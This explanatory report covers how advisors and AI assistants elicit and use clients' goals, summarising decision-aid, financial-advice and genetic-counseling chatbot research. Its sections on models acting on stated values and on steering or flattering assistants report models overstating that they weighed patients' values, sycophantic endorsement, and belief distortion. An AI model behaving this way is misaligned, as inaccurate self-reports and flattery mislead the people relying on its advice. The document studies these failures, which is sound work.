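The case for declining to answer is that the counselor's life differs from the client's. A counselor who already has children, or whose parents are healthy, isn't weighing the same things. The question is also ambiguous, because the client may be asking for a personal choice or a professional recommendation, and these can differ. Ubel and colleagues (2011), in *Physicians recommend different treatments for patients than they would choose for themselves*, gave American doctors a choice between two treatments, one with a higher death rate and the other with unpleasant side effects.

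| Scenario | Chose the higher death rate for themselves | Recommended it to a patient |
|---|---|---|
| Colon cancer (242 doctors) | 37.8% | 24.5% |
| Avian influenza (698 doctors) | 62.9% | 48.5% |

Neither column is obviously the right advice. Doctors may be more careful when someone else will bear the result, or they may give too little weight to side effects they won't feel. Either way, a client who asks "What would you do?" should know whether the advisor's answer is what they would choose for themselves or what they recommend for the client.

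How an advisor responds may matter more than whether they reveal a preference. Greve, Veach and colleagues (2020), in *Genetic counselor and proxy patient perceptions of genetic counselor responses*, had 147 counselors and 201 women from the public rate possible replies in an imaginary prenatal session. One group rated replies in which the counselor disclosed something, and both the counselors and the women from the public gave the highest ratings to personal answers that guided or reassured the patient. Another group rated refusals to disclose, and preferred one that turned the question back in a reassuring way. The study did not compare the best answer with the best refusal, and the ratings measured how skillful a reply seemed, not whether it helped anyone decide.

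Telling a client what other clients chose may influence their decision, even if it seems neutral. For example, many people at risk of Huntington's disease decide against the test, and a client who hears this may take it as a hint to do the same. Some of the experts interviewed for *'It's a nightmare'*, a study of consent to genetic tests for children, used other parents' choices as examples when parents asked for guidance.

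A conditional answer avoids some of these problems. The counselor could say, "If you'd have a child only after a good result, I'd lean towards the test. If you'd have one either way, I'd see less reason to hurry." This gives the client advice but leaves her to say which condition applies.

### Exercises and decision aids

Clients can also weigh their goals on paper. Values clarification exercises ask people to rate, rank or compare the things that matter in a decision. One of the more formal versions, multicriteria decision analysis, has the client divide 100 points among her goals and score each option on every goal. The woman with the 50% risk might write:

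| Goal | Weight | Take the test (0 to 10) | Don't take it (0 to 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan for children | 40 | 9 | 3 |
| Keep her peace of mind | 35 | 2 | 8 |
| Avoid worrying her partner | 25 | 4 | 6 |
| Weighted average | | 5.3 | 5.5 |

The totals slightly favor not testing. If she moves five points from peace of mind to planning, taking the test scores higher, 5.65 to 5.25. She probably can't judge her own weights that precisely, so she shouldn't choose by the totals alone. She has still learned from the exercise that her choice depends on how much planning matters to her compared with peace of mind. Her scores for taking the test also have to cover both a good and a bad result, so it would help her to imagine each one before scoring.

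The evidence for such exercises is positive, but the effects are small. *Clarifying Values* (Witteman et al., 2021) combined 43 randomised trials and found that explicit exercises reduced the share of people whose choices conflicted with their values by 4 percentage points. They also reduced decisional conflict, a measure of how uncertain and unsupported people feel about a choice, by 0.2 standard deviations. Multicriteria decision analysis did better than other methods at producing choices that matched people's values, but this is less impressive given that the method works out which option fits the client's weights and the client only has to follow it. If the exercise also helped to construct those weights, a matching choice may show that the client was consistent more than that they knew what they wanted.

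Decision aids are leaflets, videos or websites that explain the options and their likely results, and help people think about what matters to them. Stacey, Lewis and colleagues (2024) reviewed 209 trials with 107,698 participants for Cochrane, which publishes reviews of medical evidence. Compared with usual care, decision aids made people 75% more likely to make an informed choice that matched their values. On 100-point scales, they raised knowledge scores by about 12 points and reduced uncertainty about personal values by about 8 points. Using an aid during a consultation made it a minute and a half longer.

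Decision aids made no clear difference to regret. Part of their benefit probably comes from the information they provide, since people who know little about their options can't make an informed choice, however well they know their values. The woman deciding whether to be tested for Huntington's disease may already understand the test fully, so she might gain less from an aid than someone choosing between two unfamiliar heart treatments.

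### Whether models act on stated values

An AI assistant can write a pros and cons chart or a double-sided reflection in seconds, but we know less about whether its advice changes when a client says what matters to her. Basu tested this in *The Value Sensitivity Gap* (March 2026) with four language models, all since superseded. Each model read two short medical cases based on the notes of American care workers. One patient was having chemotherapy, and the other had chest discomfort, anxiety and a substance use disorder.

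Basu presented each case under 13 conditions. In one, the patient stated no preference. In each of the other 12, the patient stated a preference at one extreme on one of six subjects: autonomy, quality versus length of life, risk, the burden of treatment, cost, and natural versus conventional remedies. For example, one patient cared more about quality of life than about living longer. The models had to recommend a treatment and rate how aggressive it was from 1 to 5. Two cases, 13 conditions and four models made 104 trials.

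| Model | Aggressiveness with no stated preference | Average shift when the patient stated one | Shifts in the expected direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 3.5 | 0.6 points | 75% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.0 | 1.1 points | 100% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 2.0 | 0.7 points | 75% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 2.0 | 0.5 points | 62.5% |

Every model reported that it had acknowledged the patient's values in every trial where the patient stated any. Three of the four also reported that those values had always influenced the recommendation. DeepSeek-R1, which shifted the most, reported this in about 95% of trials. A client therefore can't rely on an assistant's assurance that it has considered what she said.

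The shifts, which Basu considers modest, are larger than the paper suggests. In one place the paper puts them at 3% to 7% of the maximum, but 0.5 to 1.1 points on a scale with a range of four points is 13% to 27%. Even these higher percentages are underestimates, because only a model that started at one end of the scale could move four points. DeepSeek-R1 started in the middle, so it could move at most two points, and on average it moved more than half that far. Nobody knows how far the models should have moved, since a patient's dislike of medication may not justify leaving chest pain untreated. The models also rated their own recommendations, and each trial ran only once.

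The differences in the first column may matter more to a client who says nothing about her values. Without information about what the patient wanted, GPT-5.2 favored more aggressive treatment than Claude 4.5 Sonnet did. The prompt required a recommendation, so the models couldn't stay neutral, but someone who asks an ordinary assistant "Should I take the test?" is also asking for a recommendation.

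Basu then tried six ways of making GPT-5.2 more responsive in the heart case. Having it score each treatment against the patient's values, as in multicriteria decision analysis, and having it disclose its default leaning each raised the share of shifts in the expected direction from 50% to 62.5%, or one more condition out of eight. None of the six methods made a statistically significant difference. Telling the model to list the patient's values before reasoning slightly reduced its average shift, so an assistant that repeats a client's goals back to her may still not use them.

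### Assistants that steer or flatter

An assistant can also sway a client who never asked for its opinion. In *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment* (2023), Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl showed American participants advice from ChatGPT on whether to sacrifice one person to save five. ChatGPT had argued for both answers on different occasions, and participants tended to adopt whichever answer they read, even when they knew it came from a chatbot. About 80% believed the advice hadn't affected them. The dilemma was hypothetical and the model is old, but the result is a reason not to rely on users to notice when an assistant is steering them.

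Flattery pushes a client towards whatever she already seems to favor. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) found that 11 models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did. In two experiments with 1,604 participants, some of whom discussed a conflict from their own lives, a flattering model left people more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. These participants also rated the model's answers as better and trusted it more.

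Those ratings give companies a reason to train models that flatter. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that was too agreeable, saying it had relied too much on short-term feedback from users. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examined 1.5 million conversations with Claude for signs that the assistant might distort a user's beliefs, values or actions. Severe cases made up fewer than one in a thousand conversations, but they were more common when people discussed relationships and other personal matters. Users tended to rate conversations more favorably when the potential for distortion was greater.

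A client who is torn is especially exposed to flattery because she gives the assistant two positions to agree with. It may praise her courage when she types "I think I'd rather know" and her wisdom when she types "I think I'd rather not know" the next day. She could end up sure of whichever goal she mentioned last. An assistant that remembers both conversations could instead remind her of her earlier message, ask what has changed, and hold back its praise until she has imagined a bad result as well as a good one.

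## Checking that the goals were understood and used

A client can work out exactly what she wants and still get a plan that doesn't reflect it. Her advisor may write the goal down wrongly, or write it down correctly and then give advice that doesn't depend on it. Take the 55-year-old who wanted to retire at 60 to see more of her mother. A planner who notes "wants to travel" will plan for the wrong thing. Another planner might note the mother's illness, mention it on the first page of the plan, and then recommend saving hard until 60, which is the advice anyone asking about early retirement would have got.

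A client can catch mistakes in the advisor's note of her goal by reading it. To tell whether the advisor used an accurate note, she also has to find out whether a different goal would have led to a different plan.

### Playback

In playback, the advisor restates the client's goals, aloud or in writing, and asks her to correct them. Keeney did this at Seagate by sending each executive a written list after the interview. The planner in the retirement example might say, "You want weekdays with your mother while she still knows you. You don't mind working until 65 if you can have that. You need about $50,000 a year to live on. I've assumed you don't want to move nearer to her, but you never said so. What have I got wrong?"

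The planner gives the reason for the goal because "more free time" alone would also fit a plan that started in five years. The planner also separates what the client said from what the planner assumed, since an assumption is more likely to be wrong. The planner words the closing question as if there is a mistake to find, because "Is that right?" would encourage a polite yes, much as "Is there anything else?" encourages a no.

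A client may also approve a summary that leaves out what matters. The patient who could no longer take naproxen might well have agreed with the nurse's note of "gastric problems", because their stomach was upset. If the nurse had asked, "You've had to stop your painkiller, so what are you doing about the pain?", the patient would have found it harder to agree without thinking. Advisors can reduce this risk by using the client's own words and saying what follows from them.

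Repeating a client's goals back to her corrects only the goals that have come up, so it can't replace a master list of goals or asking "what else?" a second time. It can also shape a preference that is still forming, if she adopts the planner's tidy account of her reasons as her own.

### Written statements and later review

Investment advisors have a standard document for recording goals, the investment policy statement. According to CFA Institute's *Elements of an Investment Policy Statement for Individual Investors* (2010), a guide from an international association of investment professionals, it should cover what the money is for, how much risk the client can tolerate, what cash they need, which investments they refuse to hold, and who is responsible for each task. The guide's invented examples turn general wishes into conditions that somebody can check:

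| What the client cares about | What the statement specifies |
|---|---|
| Retiring on time | Investments must grow by 4% a year above inflation for her to retire in 2017 |
| Avoiding a disastrous loss | A loss of more than 33% in any 12 months is intolerable, and at that point the advisor should act to limit further losses |
| Having cash available | The client can sell up to 15% of the portfolio at five days' notice without losing capital |
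| Following her religion | No companies that earn money from products contrary to Catholic teaching, with a monthly check by the advisor |

Conditions like these help with both kinds of mistake. The client can check before signing whether 33% is really her limit, and a year later anyone can check from the portfolio whether the advisor kept to it. Neither check would be possible if the statement said only "moderate risk tolerance." The guide also recommends rereading the statement when markets fall and the client is tempted to sell in a panic. It warns that templates almost always leave out something relevant to the individual investor. The advice comes from experienced practitioners, and the guide offers no evidence that clients with a policy statement end up with more suitable investments.

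An architect can ask the client to sign the brief in the same way before design begins. For the school, the board's signature would confirm that it wants four common rooms and has $16 million to spend. But a signature is better evidence that clients accept the brief than that they understand it. Clients who say a set of plans is clear can still have missed the width of a doorway. The teachers won't have signed the brief. So at the end of each design stage, the architect can go through the brief line by line and show the client which part of the drawings meets each goal. If no part of the drawings helps quiet pupils get to know an adult, the architect recorded that goal but didn't use it.

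Advisors also need to recheck goals later. One of the sample policy statements has the advisor review it with the clients at least once a year. But if a client gives a new answer at the review, the answer alone doesn't show whether she has changed her mind or just ticked a different box. Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026), in *Same Person, Different Advice*, looked at 3,712 American households that answered the same question about financial risk in 2007 and again in 2009. The question had four possible answers, and 41% chose a different one the second time. The 2008 financial crisis must explain some of the changes, but the average answer barely moved. In a separate study with no crisis in between, a third of people changed their answer by two or more points on a scale from 0 to 10 within six months.

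Bakshi and colleagues then ran an experiment that comes close to testing playback. They gave seven current language models the details of 200 of these households, including the previous answer about risk and a new answer one level away from it. When the models advised immediately, the new answer moved the recommended share of stocks by 33.5 percentage points on average. In another version, the advisor first asked about the new answer. If the client said they had picked the wrong statement, the advice moved by only 1.9 points. If the client said the change was deliberate, the advice moved about 12% further than without the question.

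Warning the models that people's answers are unreliable worked much less well. It roughly halved the unwanted movement, but it also halved the response to changes the client meant. Asking the question would probably help real clients less than it did in the study, because the researchers wrote both the question and the replies, and the replies were unambiguous. Still, an advisor can easily copy the method by showing the client last year's answer beside this year's and asking what changed.

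### How well assistants record a client's goals

*Are Generative AI Agents Effective Personalized Financial Advisors?* (Takayanagi, Izumi and colleagues, 2025) looked at both how an AI assistant recorded preferences and the advice it then gave. In a laboratory study, 64 people played investors with preferences assigned by the researchers. The assistant asked what they wanted and then discussed possible investments with them, and they ranked the shares on offer.

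A human expert captured 85% of the investors' preferences, while the assistants captured 70% on average and only 53% for one type of investor. The assistants could struggle when an investor's needs conflicted.

The researchers then compared each participant's ranking of the shares with an expert's ranking for the same type of investor. They used a rank correlation, which is around 0 if the two orders are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. With four shares, for example, someone who swapped the expert's first two choices and also the last two would score 0.6.

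| What the assistant had to go on | Match with the expert's ranking |
|---|---|
| Preferences it had elicited well | 0.48 |
| No personal information | 0.11 |
| Preferences it had elicited badly | −0.23 |

Participants the assistant misunderstood did worse than those who got generic advice. An assistant that isn't sure it has understood a client may therefore do less harm by giving general information than by tailoring its advice to a guess. But participants weren't randomly assigned to be understood or misunderstood, so the misunderstanding may not explain the whole difference. Someone with a poor grasp of their role could have both confused the assistant and ranked the shares badly.

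The participants were poor judges of the advice. They preferred an extroverted assistant to a more reserved one, even though the extroverted one gave them worse advice. A company that used satisfaction scores to check whether its assistant understood people could choose the wrong version.

The model was small and is now old, so a current assistant would probably capture more than 70%. The participants were also role-playing, with a fixed set of preferences to report and no money at stake.

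### Whether the advice depends on the goals

*One Size Fits None* (Ross and Lo, 2026) tested whether AI models that have a client's full details use them. Ross and Lo invented 1,000 clients who differed in age, income, savings, debts, dependents, risk tolerance, and when they would need the money, among other details. Four OpenAI models each divided every client's money among 20 investment products. Ross and Lo then fitted a simpler statistical model to predict the recommendations from the clients' details, and calculated how much each detail contributed to the prediction.

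To summarise the result, they borrowed a formula that economists use to measure how far a few firms dominate a market. If the contributions of the *k* details are *s*₁, *s*₂ and so on, and add up to 1, the concentration index is

*s*₁² + *s*₂² + … + *s*ₖ².

If five details contribute 0.2 each, the index is 5 × 0.2² = 0.20. If one contributes 0.8 and the other four contribute 0.05 each, the index is 0.8² + 4 × 0.05² = 0.65. An index of 1 means that only one detail contributed.

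For the share of money in stocks, GPT-4o scored 0.78. It relied overwhelmingly on the client's stated tolerance for risk, and the newer models relied on it less:

| Model | Contribution of stated risk tolerance to the share in stocks | The same, when the model had to search the web first |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 88% | 81% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 69% | 62% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54% | 63% |
| GPT-5.4 | 55% | 51% |

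Ross and Lo call the reliance on one or two details "heuristic collapse". They argue that an advisor has to consider a client's capacity for risk as well as their willingness to take it. A client who likes risk but needs the money for a house next year doesn't have time to wait for the market to recover. An early test, *Using GPT-4 for Financial Advice*, likewise found that the model's portfolios barely changed with how long the client could invest for. GPT-5.4, the most capable of the four models that Ross and Lo tested, based its decisions on more of the client's details, but risk tolerance still influenced them more than all the other details combined.

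A high score isn't always a fault. For accounts with tax advantages, the detail that contributed most was whether the client had an education goal (84% for GPT-4o and 73% for GPT-5.4). The products included a college savings plan, which there is little reason to recommend to somebody with no education to pay for. So anyone using the index needs some idea of which details should matter to the decision. The invented clients were also odd, because their details varied almost independently. A 25-year-old was about as likely as a 70-year-old to have millions in savings.

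Ross and Lo's results suggest that a client couldn't spot generic advice by comparing her plan with a friend's. They measured how much different clients' portfolios overlapped, on a scale from 0 (nothing in common) to 1 (identical). GPT-4o's portfolios overlapped least, at 0.26, compared with 0.36 for GPT-5.4, even though GPT-4o relied most on a single answer.

The explanations that come with the advice are no better as a guide. When GPT-5.4 had to search the web first, its portfolios for different clients became more alike. But when two other language models compared its explanations with and without the search for a sample of 100 clients, they judged the one written after a search to be better tailored to the client in 37% of comparisons and worse in about 3%, with the rest tied. Like the medical models that always reported having considered the patient's values, GPT-5.4 could describe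 a client's situation without giving it more weight in its advice.

Newer models still depend heavily on stated risk tolerance. In their main test, Bakshi and colleagues gave seven models the details of 800 real households and changed only the answer about risk, using the two answers each household had given. Where the answers differed, the recommended share of stocks moved by 24 to 35 percentage points, depending on the model. Repeating the same question moved it by only 0.6 to 4.2 points, so the models were responding to the answer.

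That may be too strong a response to one uncertain answer. In another test, clients rated their willingness to take risks from 0 to 10. GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash recommended no stocks for every client who answered 0, whatever their age or wealth. Yet ignoring such an answer can be just as bad, because some clients will mean it. When Bakshi and colleagues told the models that answers about risk were unreliable, the average share of stocks the models recommended to clients who had refused to take any risk rose from 4% to 22%.

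### Whether human advisors do better

Human advisors often tailor their advice less than clients might expect. *Retail Financial Advice*, a working paper by Foerster, Linnainmaa and colleagues (2014), studied 581,044 clients of 5,920 Canadian advisors. At the start of the relationship, the advisors had recorded each client's risk tolerance, financial knowledge, income, wealth and investment horizon on a form.

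These answers, together with age, sex and other details, explained only 13.1% of the variation in how much of their portfolios clients held in stocks. Adding the identity of the advisor raised this to 31.6%, so the advisor accounted for more of the variation than everything the researchers knew about the client. A client with a fairly bold advisor (at the 75th percentile) would typically have 20 percentage points more in stocks than a client with the same details and a fairly cautious advisor (at the 25th).

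Advisors paid some attention to the forms, since the most risk-tolerant clients held about 80% in stocks and the least tolerant about 40%. But they also seem to have projected their own tastes onto clients. Among advisors who invested through their own firm, each extra 10 percentage points they held in stocks went with 2.5 extra points in their clients' stock holdings. A later study, *The Misguided Beliefs of Financial Advisors* (Linnainmaa, Melzer and Previtero, 2021), also found that advisors typically invest their own money as they advise their clients to, which makes it less likely that they simply recommend whatever earns them a commission.

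Foerster and colleagues tested whether advisors influence what clients invest in or whether bold clients choose bold advisors. They looked at clients who had to change advisors because the old one had apparently retired, died or left the business. The clients' own lasting tendencies explained 31.3% of the variation in what they newly invested in, and adding the advisor raised this to 47.5%. So the advisor made a difference even for the same client.

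The results for people and models aren't directly comparable. The Canadian records show what clients owned, including old investments they had kept and cases where they overruled the advisor, while the tests of models show recommendations to people who could not object. A goal that a client mentioned only in conversation would also appear in the Canadian data as unexplained variation, because it was not on the form. Still, human advisors and models seem prone to different mistakes. Bakshi and colleagues cite research in which a language model's advice varied about three times as much with stated risk tolerance as human advisors' advice did. Clients might therefore ask a human advisor how they invest their own money, but they have more reason to ask an assistant how it used what they told it besides their risk tolerance.

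### Why clients miss mistakes

Clients are supposed to be the last check on whether advice meets their goals, but they may check less carefully after an assistant has asked them good questions. In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had 180 people use an assistant for three everyday decisions each, such as choosing an apartment or planning a group dinner. Everyone could see a list of requirements throughout. For half of the participants, the assistant asked two clarifying questions about each decision before answering. Of the three answers each person received, one met all the requirements and the other two each broke one.

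| | No questions | Two questions |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted a faulty answer unchanged | 39% | 52% |
| Accepted a correct answer unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Average time spent reviewing an answer | 81 seconds | 55 seconds |
| Felt the assistant understood what mattered to them (1 to 7) | 4.9 | 5.4 |
| Felt a need to double-check (1 to 7) | 5.7 | 5.1 |

The questions made people more willing to accept both good and bad answers. Part of this was reasonable, because the assistant that asked about people's preferences followed them, while the other picked options at random and so gave its users more to complain about. Requests for changes based on personal taste fell from 19% of answers to 11%. When Zheng and colleagues looked only at the paragraph containing the fault, the difference between the two groups was not statistically significant. People's general trust in the assistant didn't differ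 significantly either.

The clearest warning is that people who were asked questions accepted 60% of faulty answers when the fault was in something the assistant had asked about, compared with 43% when it was in something else. They were also less likely to name the fault when asking for changes (23% compared with 37%). In one decision, the user needed to buy a smart lock and have it installed within a week. The assistant asked whether they wanted to install it themselves. If they said yes, the faulty answer recommended a lock they could install themselves but that would take two weeks to arrive. The answer matched what the user had just said, which may have made the missed deadline easier to overlook.

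Zheng and colleagues suggest two explanations. People may feel that a subject is settled once they have discussed it, or they may check less carefully when an answer visibly follows their preference. The experiment can't distinguish between these. If the first is right, playback could have the same effect, since a client who has just heard an accurate summary of her goals might read the plan less carefully. The decisions were also imaginary, and participants might have taken more care with their own apartment or car.

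These results don't settle whether an assistant should ask questions, since the questions also led to answers that suited people better. The researchers recommend that the assistant check its work more thoroughly on the subjects it asked about. It could also tell users which requirements it has checked, or ask them to compare one part of the answer with a specific requirement. The researchers have not yet tested these remedies.

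### A checking procedure

An advisor can start by playing the client's goals back, marking any assumptions, and waiting for corrections before recommending anything. After making a recommendation, the advisor should explain what each goal changed in it. For the client with the ill mother, "weekdays now" led to the three-day week, and "$50,000 a year to live on" led to keeping $33,000 in cash. If a goal changed nothing, the advisor should say so, because the client may know why it should have. Fixed limits such as deadlines and budgets need a separate check, starting with the subjects the advisor asked about.

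This still relies on the advisor's account of their own reasoning, which may be wrong. With an AI assistant, the client can test that account by changing one stated goal and seeing whether the advice changes. She should decide beforehand how the advice should change, and use a new conversation each time with any memory feature turned off, so that the assistant's earlier answers can't affect the new ones. She also needs to repeat the original request, because the advice may vary a little even when the request is the same.

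In an invented example, a user has $40,000 to invest, describes her risk tolerance as moderate, and won't need the money for 15 years. She asks three times what share she should put in stocks, then makes three separate changes and asks three times after each.

| Request | Recommended share of stocks |
|---|---|
| Original | 60%, 65%, 60% |
| She needs the money in 2 years | 60%, 55%, 60% |
| Her tolerance for risk is low | 30%, 30%, 35% |
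| She mentions a different hobby | 60%, 60%, 65% |

The assistant is using her answer about risk but almost ignoring the date she needs the money. Someone who needs the money in two years should usually hold far less in stocks, because prices could fall just before they have to sell. She should point this out and ask for a new recommendation.

Three attempts at each version are enough for a rough test. If a change had no effect, the chance that all three new answers would be lower than all three original ones is at most 1 in 20, since there are 20 equally likely ways to divide six different numbers into two groups of three. Small changes can be hard to detect because models tend to give round numbers. Without web search, at least 89% of the percentages that Ross and Lo's models recommended were multiples of five. Changing the date from 15 years to 2 is therefore a better test than changing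 it from 15 to 13.

The hobby checks for the opposite problem, advice that depends on something irrelevant. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Yousefi, Aiersilan and colleagues (2026) asked six models the same four questions about giving up smoking on behalf of 12 invented users. The answers depended on who seemed to be asking. Some of that is welcome, since a teenager and a doctor may need different explanations, but the researchers argue that everyone should get the core medical facts relevant to them.

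A change in the advice shows only that the goal had some effect, which may have been too large or in the wrong direction. Unchanged advice can also be correct. Someone who wants to retire early to garden may need the same savings plan as someone who wants to retire early to paint.

A client can't make a human planner forget her and start again, but she can ask, "What would you have recommended if my mother were well?" A planner who can't name any difference has probably given her standard advice. A fluent answer is weaker evidence that the advice was tailored to her, because people can invent plausible reasons for what they have already decided. The planner's firm can check more reliably, because it can compare clients across advisors, as Foerster and colleagues did.

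Few people will run 12 conversations before choosing a restaurant, or even before investing $40,000, but the company that provides the assistant can do it for them. Bakshi and colleagues' audit took 47,264 requests and cost about $98, excluding the experiment on clarifying questions.

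## Trials of chatbots in place of genetic counselors

Many of the tests of AI assistants described so far used simulated clients or people playing a role. In genetic counseling, researchers have had chatbots handle part of the conversation with real clients. In the largest trial, a chatbot replaced the counseling session that normally comes before a genetic test.

### The BRIDGE trial

*Uptake of Cancer Genetic Services for Chatbot vs Standard-of-Care Delivery Models* (Kaphingst, Kohlmann and colleagues, 2024) reports on BRIDGE, a trial that ran from 2020 to 2023 at health systems in Utah and New York. Software searched medical records for patients aged 25 to 60 who had never had cancer but whose family history qualified them for a genetic test. The researchers drew a random sample of these patients, which came to 3,073 people after eligibility checks. An ethics board had waived consent,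 so the sample wasn't limited to people who volunteer for research.

Everyone received a message recommending genetic services. It invited 1,519 people to book an appointment with a genetic counselor, usually by phone, and gave the other 1,554 a link to a chatbot. Staff reminded people who didn't respond and phoned them up to twice.

*Bridging Technology and Pretest Genetic Services* (Yi, 2025) describes the chatbot as rule-based, with scripted answers. After a video from the site's lead counselor, the chatbot asked how many children and siblings the client had. It then explained the basics of inherited cancer and offered more detail on nine topics. Clients could type a question at any time, and if the script had no answer, the software sent the question to staff. At the end, the chatbot asked whether the client wanted the test, and clients could answer "yes", "no" or "I'm not sure yet".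 Assistants then contacted clients to confirm their decisions, so BRIDGE tested the chatbot together with staff support.

| Outcome | Offered the chatbot | Offered a counselor | Difference in percentage points (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opened the chat or booked an appointment | 31.0% | 29.2% | 1.7 (−1.5 to 5.0) |
| Finished the chat or appointment | 25.7% | 23.8% | 2.0 (−1.1 to 5.0) |
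| Ordered a test | 15.0% | 18.1% | −3.1 (−5.7 to −0.5) |
| Completed a test | 12.3% | 13.6% | −1.3 (−3.7 to 1.1) |

### What equivalence means

An ordinary trial may find no significant difference between two groups only because it was too small to detect one. An equivalence trial guards against this by setting a margin, the largest difference the researchers would treat as unimportant. They can claim equivalence only if the whole confidence interval for the difference falls inside that margin. Kaphingst and colleagues set margins of 11 percentage points for finishing the chat or appointment and 5 for completing a test, and both confidence intervals fell within them.

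Test orders did not meet the criterion for equivalence, because the confidence interval reaches −5.7. The interval also excludes zero, so the chatbot group ordered significantly fewer tests. The gap was smaller for completed tests because 82% of the chatbot group's orders led to a completed test, compared with 75% in the counselor group. Results also varied by site, and the New York site, analyzed on its own, did not show equivalence for completed tests.

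The equivalence margin for testing was wide. Only 13.6% of the counselor group completed a test, so a chatbot that lowered that figure by almost 5 points would have counted as equivalent despite reducing testing by more than a third. The data rule out a reduction that large, but not one of about a quarter. The trial's protocol, *Comparing models of delivery for cancer genetics services*, gives different margins, from 8 points below to 17 above for counseling and from 4 below to 11 above for testing. Both main results also fall within these margins.

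### Why equal uptake doesn't show that goals were found

Uptake figures like these are a poor measure of how well a method finds out what clients want. They count a client who took the test as a success even if that client would have been happier not knowing, and they count a client who decided against testing after talking with a counselor the same as someone who deleted the message. Kaphingst and colleagues also describe an earlier trial, MAGENTA, that compared four ways of offering tests. The two groups with no individual counseling beforehand had the highest rates of completed testing, so judging the methods by uptake would favor leaving that counseling out.

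Uptake was a reasonable measure for the researchers' question. In the University of Utah's *Can chatbots help with testing for cancer risk?*, lead author Kimberly Kaphingst says they wanted to know whether a chatbot could be another way to offer genetic services with similar outcomes. Most people with an inherited cancer risk don't know they have it, and those who find out can have more screening or preventive treatment. The researchers recommend that future studies look at emotional responses, such as regret about the decision.

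The invented client who hadn't spoken to her sister for four years could have finished the chat, clicked "yes" and completed the test without anyone learning of the estrangement. The chatbot would have asked how many siblings she had, and she would have answered "one". Yi's description of the script mentions no question about what a client hopes to learn or is afraid of. A counselor might have missed the estrangement too, but could at least have asked "what else?"

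### What the chat records show

Yi analysed the records of 468 people who started the chat, and 391 finished it. Most of the 77 who dropped out left before seeing any information. Of those who finished, 315 said yes to testing, 8 said no and 68 were not sure. The format suited some people's schedules, since 73 people started between ten at night and two in the morning.

Clients were selective about what they read. About 77% of those who finished opened the introduction to genetics, which came first, and 31% opened the topic on lowering risk. Like counseling clients who arrive unsure why they were referred, 28% wanted to know what in their medical record had led to the invitation. Only four people asked for more on risk percentages, and nobody opened the topic on why those percentages are uncertain. A menu of topics seems a poor way to find out whether a client has understood the uncertainty.

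Only 41 of the clients who finished the chat (10.5%) typed a question. Of their 62 questions, 17 were about cost and insurance coverage, and many others were about practical matters such as how long results take. A few hinted at a more personal concern, such as when one client asked whether their husband could have the test, because both his parents had had cancer. A script can treat that as a question about eligibility, but a counselor might ask whose risk worried the client more.

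People who typed a question were less likely to choose testing than those who typed nothing (odds ratio 0.46). If 82% of those who typed nothing chose testing, about 68% of otherwise similar people who typed a question would. People who opened three or more topics were also less likely to choose testing than those who opened none (odds ratio 0.33).

Both findings are fragile. The confidence interval for typed questions runs from 0.22 to 0.96. When Yi added race and ethnicity to the analysis, which meant dropping 34 people with missing data, neither association remained statistically significant. The analysis also combined "no" and "not sure" answers. Only eight people said no, so those who asked questions were probably more often undecided than opposed.

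People may have asked questions because they were already unsure. Yi favors a version of this explanation, suggesting that people who want a lot of information find it harder to decide on the spot. A small pilot of the same chatbot fits this explanation, since clients who were unsure opened 3.7 topics on average, compared with 1.9 for those who chose testing. The chatbot may also have left people unsure by answering badly, or by sending their question to staff and asking for a decision before staff had replied. Some questions may also have raised a good reason to hesitate. Two people asked whether testing could affect their insurance in future, and someone about to apply for life insurance could sensibly wait.

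Depending on which of these explanations is right, the remedy might be more time or better answers, or none might be needed. To tell the explanations apart, researchers would need to check whether each question got a useful answer and what the client decided weeks later.

Although 315 people said yes in the chat, the whole chatbot group ordered only 233 tests, so at least 82 of the people who said yes never ordered one. Some may have changed their minds, and others may have missed the assistant's call or been ineligible.

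### Ethnicity and language

In *Genetic Test Ordering After Chatbot-Based Versus Standard Pre-Test Genetic Counseling*, Afzal (2026) used the trial's public data to check whether the chatbot affected test orders differently in different groups. Afzal found no clear difference by race, ethnicity or preferred language, but only 39 of the 3,063 people analysed preferred a language other than English. The estimate comparing Black and White patients was so imprecise that the chatbot could have done much better or much worse for Black patients. The trial also required an account on the hospital's online portal, so it provides no evidence on how the chatbot would work for people who don't use the portal.

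Afzal reports an odds ratio of 0.29 for ordering a test in the chatbot group, much lower than the 0.80 calculated from the trial's raw counts. The lower figure comes from a model that adjusts for how far each person got, for example whether they had already requested a test. Because being offered a chatbot can affect how far someone gets, the adjusted comparison is no longer randomised, and Afzal warns against reading it as the effect of the chatbot. Afzal recommends offering prompts, help with the process, or a quick transfer to a person when a client stalls.

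### Using a digital platform before seeing a counselor

Software can also prepare clients for a counselor. *Impact of a digital platform on genetic counselling encounters* (Mighton, Jan and colleagues, 2026) studied Australian parents whose seriously ill children had already had an urgent genetic test. The parents could choose extra screening for the child, for themselves, or for their risk of having another child with an inherited condition. Before a counseling session, they could use Genetics Adviser, a website with videos, example families and help with the decision. The researchers analysed transcripts of 80 sessions.

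| Average per session | All parents had used the platform (29 sessions) | Not all had (51 sessions) |
|---|---|---|
| Total length | 39.5 minutes | 40.9 minutes |
| Time spent discussing screening | 19.7 minutes | 24.6 minutes |
| Counselor's answers to parents' questions and remarks | 2.1 minutes | 4.7 minutes |
| Counselor's questions about values or understanding | 38 seconds | 56 seconds |
| Concerns raised by parents | 0.5 | 1.2 |
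| Questions the platform had already answered | 2.1 | 3.7 |

Parents who had used the platform also knew more before counseling, answering 6.4 of nine questions correctly on average, compared with 4.2 for the others. Scores after counseling were not significantly higher in either group. Of the 44 families in which all the parents had used the platform, 1 needed a repeat appointment, compared with 11 of 75 other families.

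In the transcripts, counselors spent less time asking about values or understanding when parents had used the platform, though they may have had less need to check understanding. The sessions were no shorter, so about three more minutes went to everything else, including the family tree and the child's health. Supporters of such tools hope that counselors who spend less time explaining will spend more time on what matters to each client. The transcripts don't show this happening with values. The other topics may have been exactly what the parents needed, but the researchers didn't assess that.

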